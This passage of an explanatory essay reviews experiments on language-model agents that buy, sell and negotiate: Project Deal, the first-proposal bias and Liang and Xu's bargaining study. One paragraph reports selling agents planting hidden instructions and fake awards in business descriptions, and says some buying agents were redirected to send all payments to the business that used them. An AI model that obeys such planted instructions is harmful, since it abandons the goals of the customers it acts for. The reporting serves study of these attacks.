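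The agents also strongly favoured the business that made the first proposal, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first, but in the contractor market GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of only 4.5. Taking the first proposal would not hurt the customer if the proposals were identical, but some agents never waited to see whether a better one would arrive.

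A telephone that behaved this way might accept Sprint's bid of 23 cents if it arrived first, without comparing it with MCI's bid of 18. Carriers would then gain more from investing in faster replies than in lower costs. Vickrey's auction rule works only if the telephone collects and compares all the bids, which a few lines of ordinary code can do reliably.

Some selling agents tried to manipulate the buying agents with fake awards or hidden instructions in their business descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business that used hidden instructions. The customers still wanted the same meals at the same prices, but their agents no longer pursued those goals. All the models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are a poor guide to how often current models would fail.

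### Real goods and unequal agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), language models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then bargained for a week on a messaging platform, with no fixed negotiation protocol. Each had a budget of $100 and could not consult its owner. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

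Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every employee had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer's agent paid the same seller $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

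The employees did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced, they rated the fairness of deals at an average of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. The market's rules were the same for every agent, which met Zlotkin and Rosenschein's criterion of symmetry but did not protect people with a weaker agent.

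The agents were also very different from the narrow, humourless programs that Zlotkin and Rosenschein had in mind. One employee told an agent to bargain like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so at length. Another employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already had. A short interview is a poor substitute for an explicit utility function, and an agent can bargain well for something its owner doesn't need. But the participants were volunteers who worked together, so the experiment shows little about how such agents would deal with determined opponents.

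### A comparison with equilibrium

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared language models with a game-theoretic prediction. A buyer and a seller bargain over the quantity of goods and the total payment, and the buyer knows something about demand that the seller does not. The two agents take turns making offers, and delay reduces the value of a deal. Liang and Xu told the agents the payoff formulas and the possible levels of demand, but not which offers to make. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba conducted 9,840 negotiations.

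The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, before subtracting losses from delay, captured 95.4% of the highest possible joint gain. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with the 1.25 predicted in equilibrium. The extra time wasted 21% to 34% of the possible gain, depending on how heavily delay was penalized.

| Measure | Weakest group of models | Strongest group of models |
|---|---|---|
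| Negotiations in which an agent accepted a loss-making contract | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Efficiency | 91.0% | 98.9% |

An agent that accepts a loss-making contract violates individual rationality, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein required of every deal. The strongest models did not make this mistake, but they were further from the predicted speed than the weakest ones. Liang and Xu suggest that the strongest models use the extra rounds to search for a better contract. For the weaker models, they recommend an automatic check that a contract is profitable before the agent can accept it.

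The division of the gain also depended on which company had made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models, although all had the same kind of instructions. A more capable model did not always get the better deal. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to models from the other companies. Designers who shared a protocol could not assume that the same instructions would produce the same strategy in every company's agent.

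In one respect the models behaved much as game theory would predict. How patient the agents were instructed to be accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment deliberately produced in how they divided the gain. Anthropic had found no significant benefit from telling agents to bargain aggressively, but those instructions mostly concerned manner, whereas Liang and Xu gave their agents a number for calculating how much they would lose from a delay.

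An owner can choose that number freely, whatever the owner's real loss from a delay. The agents in the experiment knew each other's stated patience, so a company could gain at the other's expense by overstating its own. By Rubinstein's formula, if both discount rates are really 0.9, an agent that makes the first offer and passes its own rate off as 0.99 gets 92% of the pie instead of 53%.
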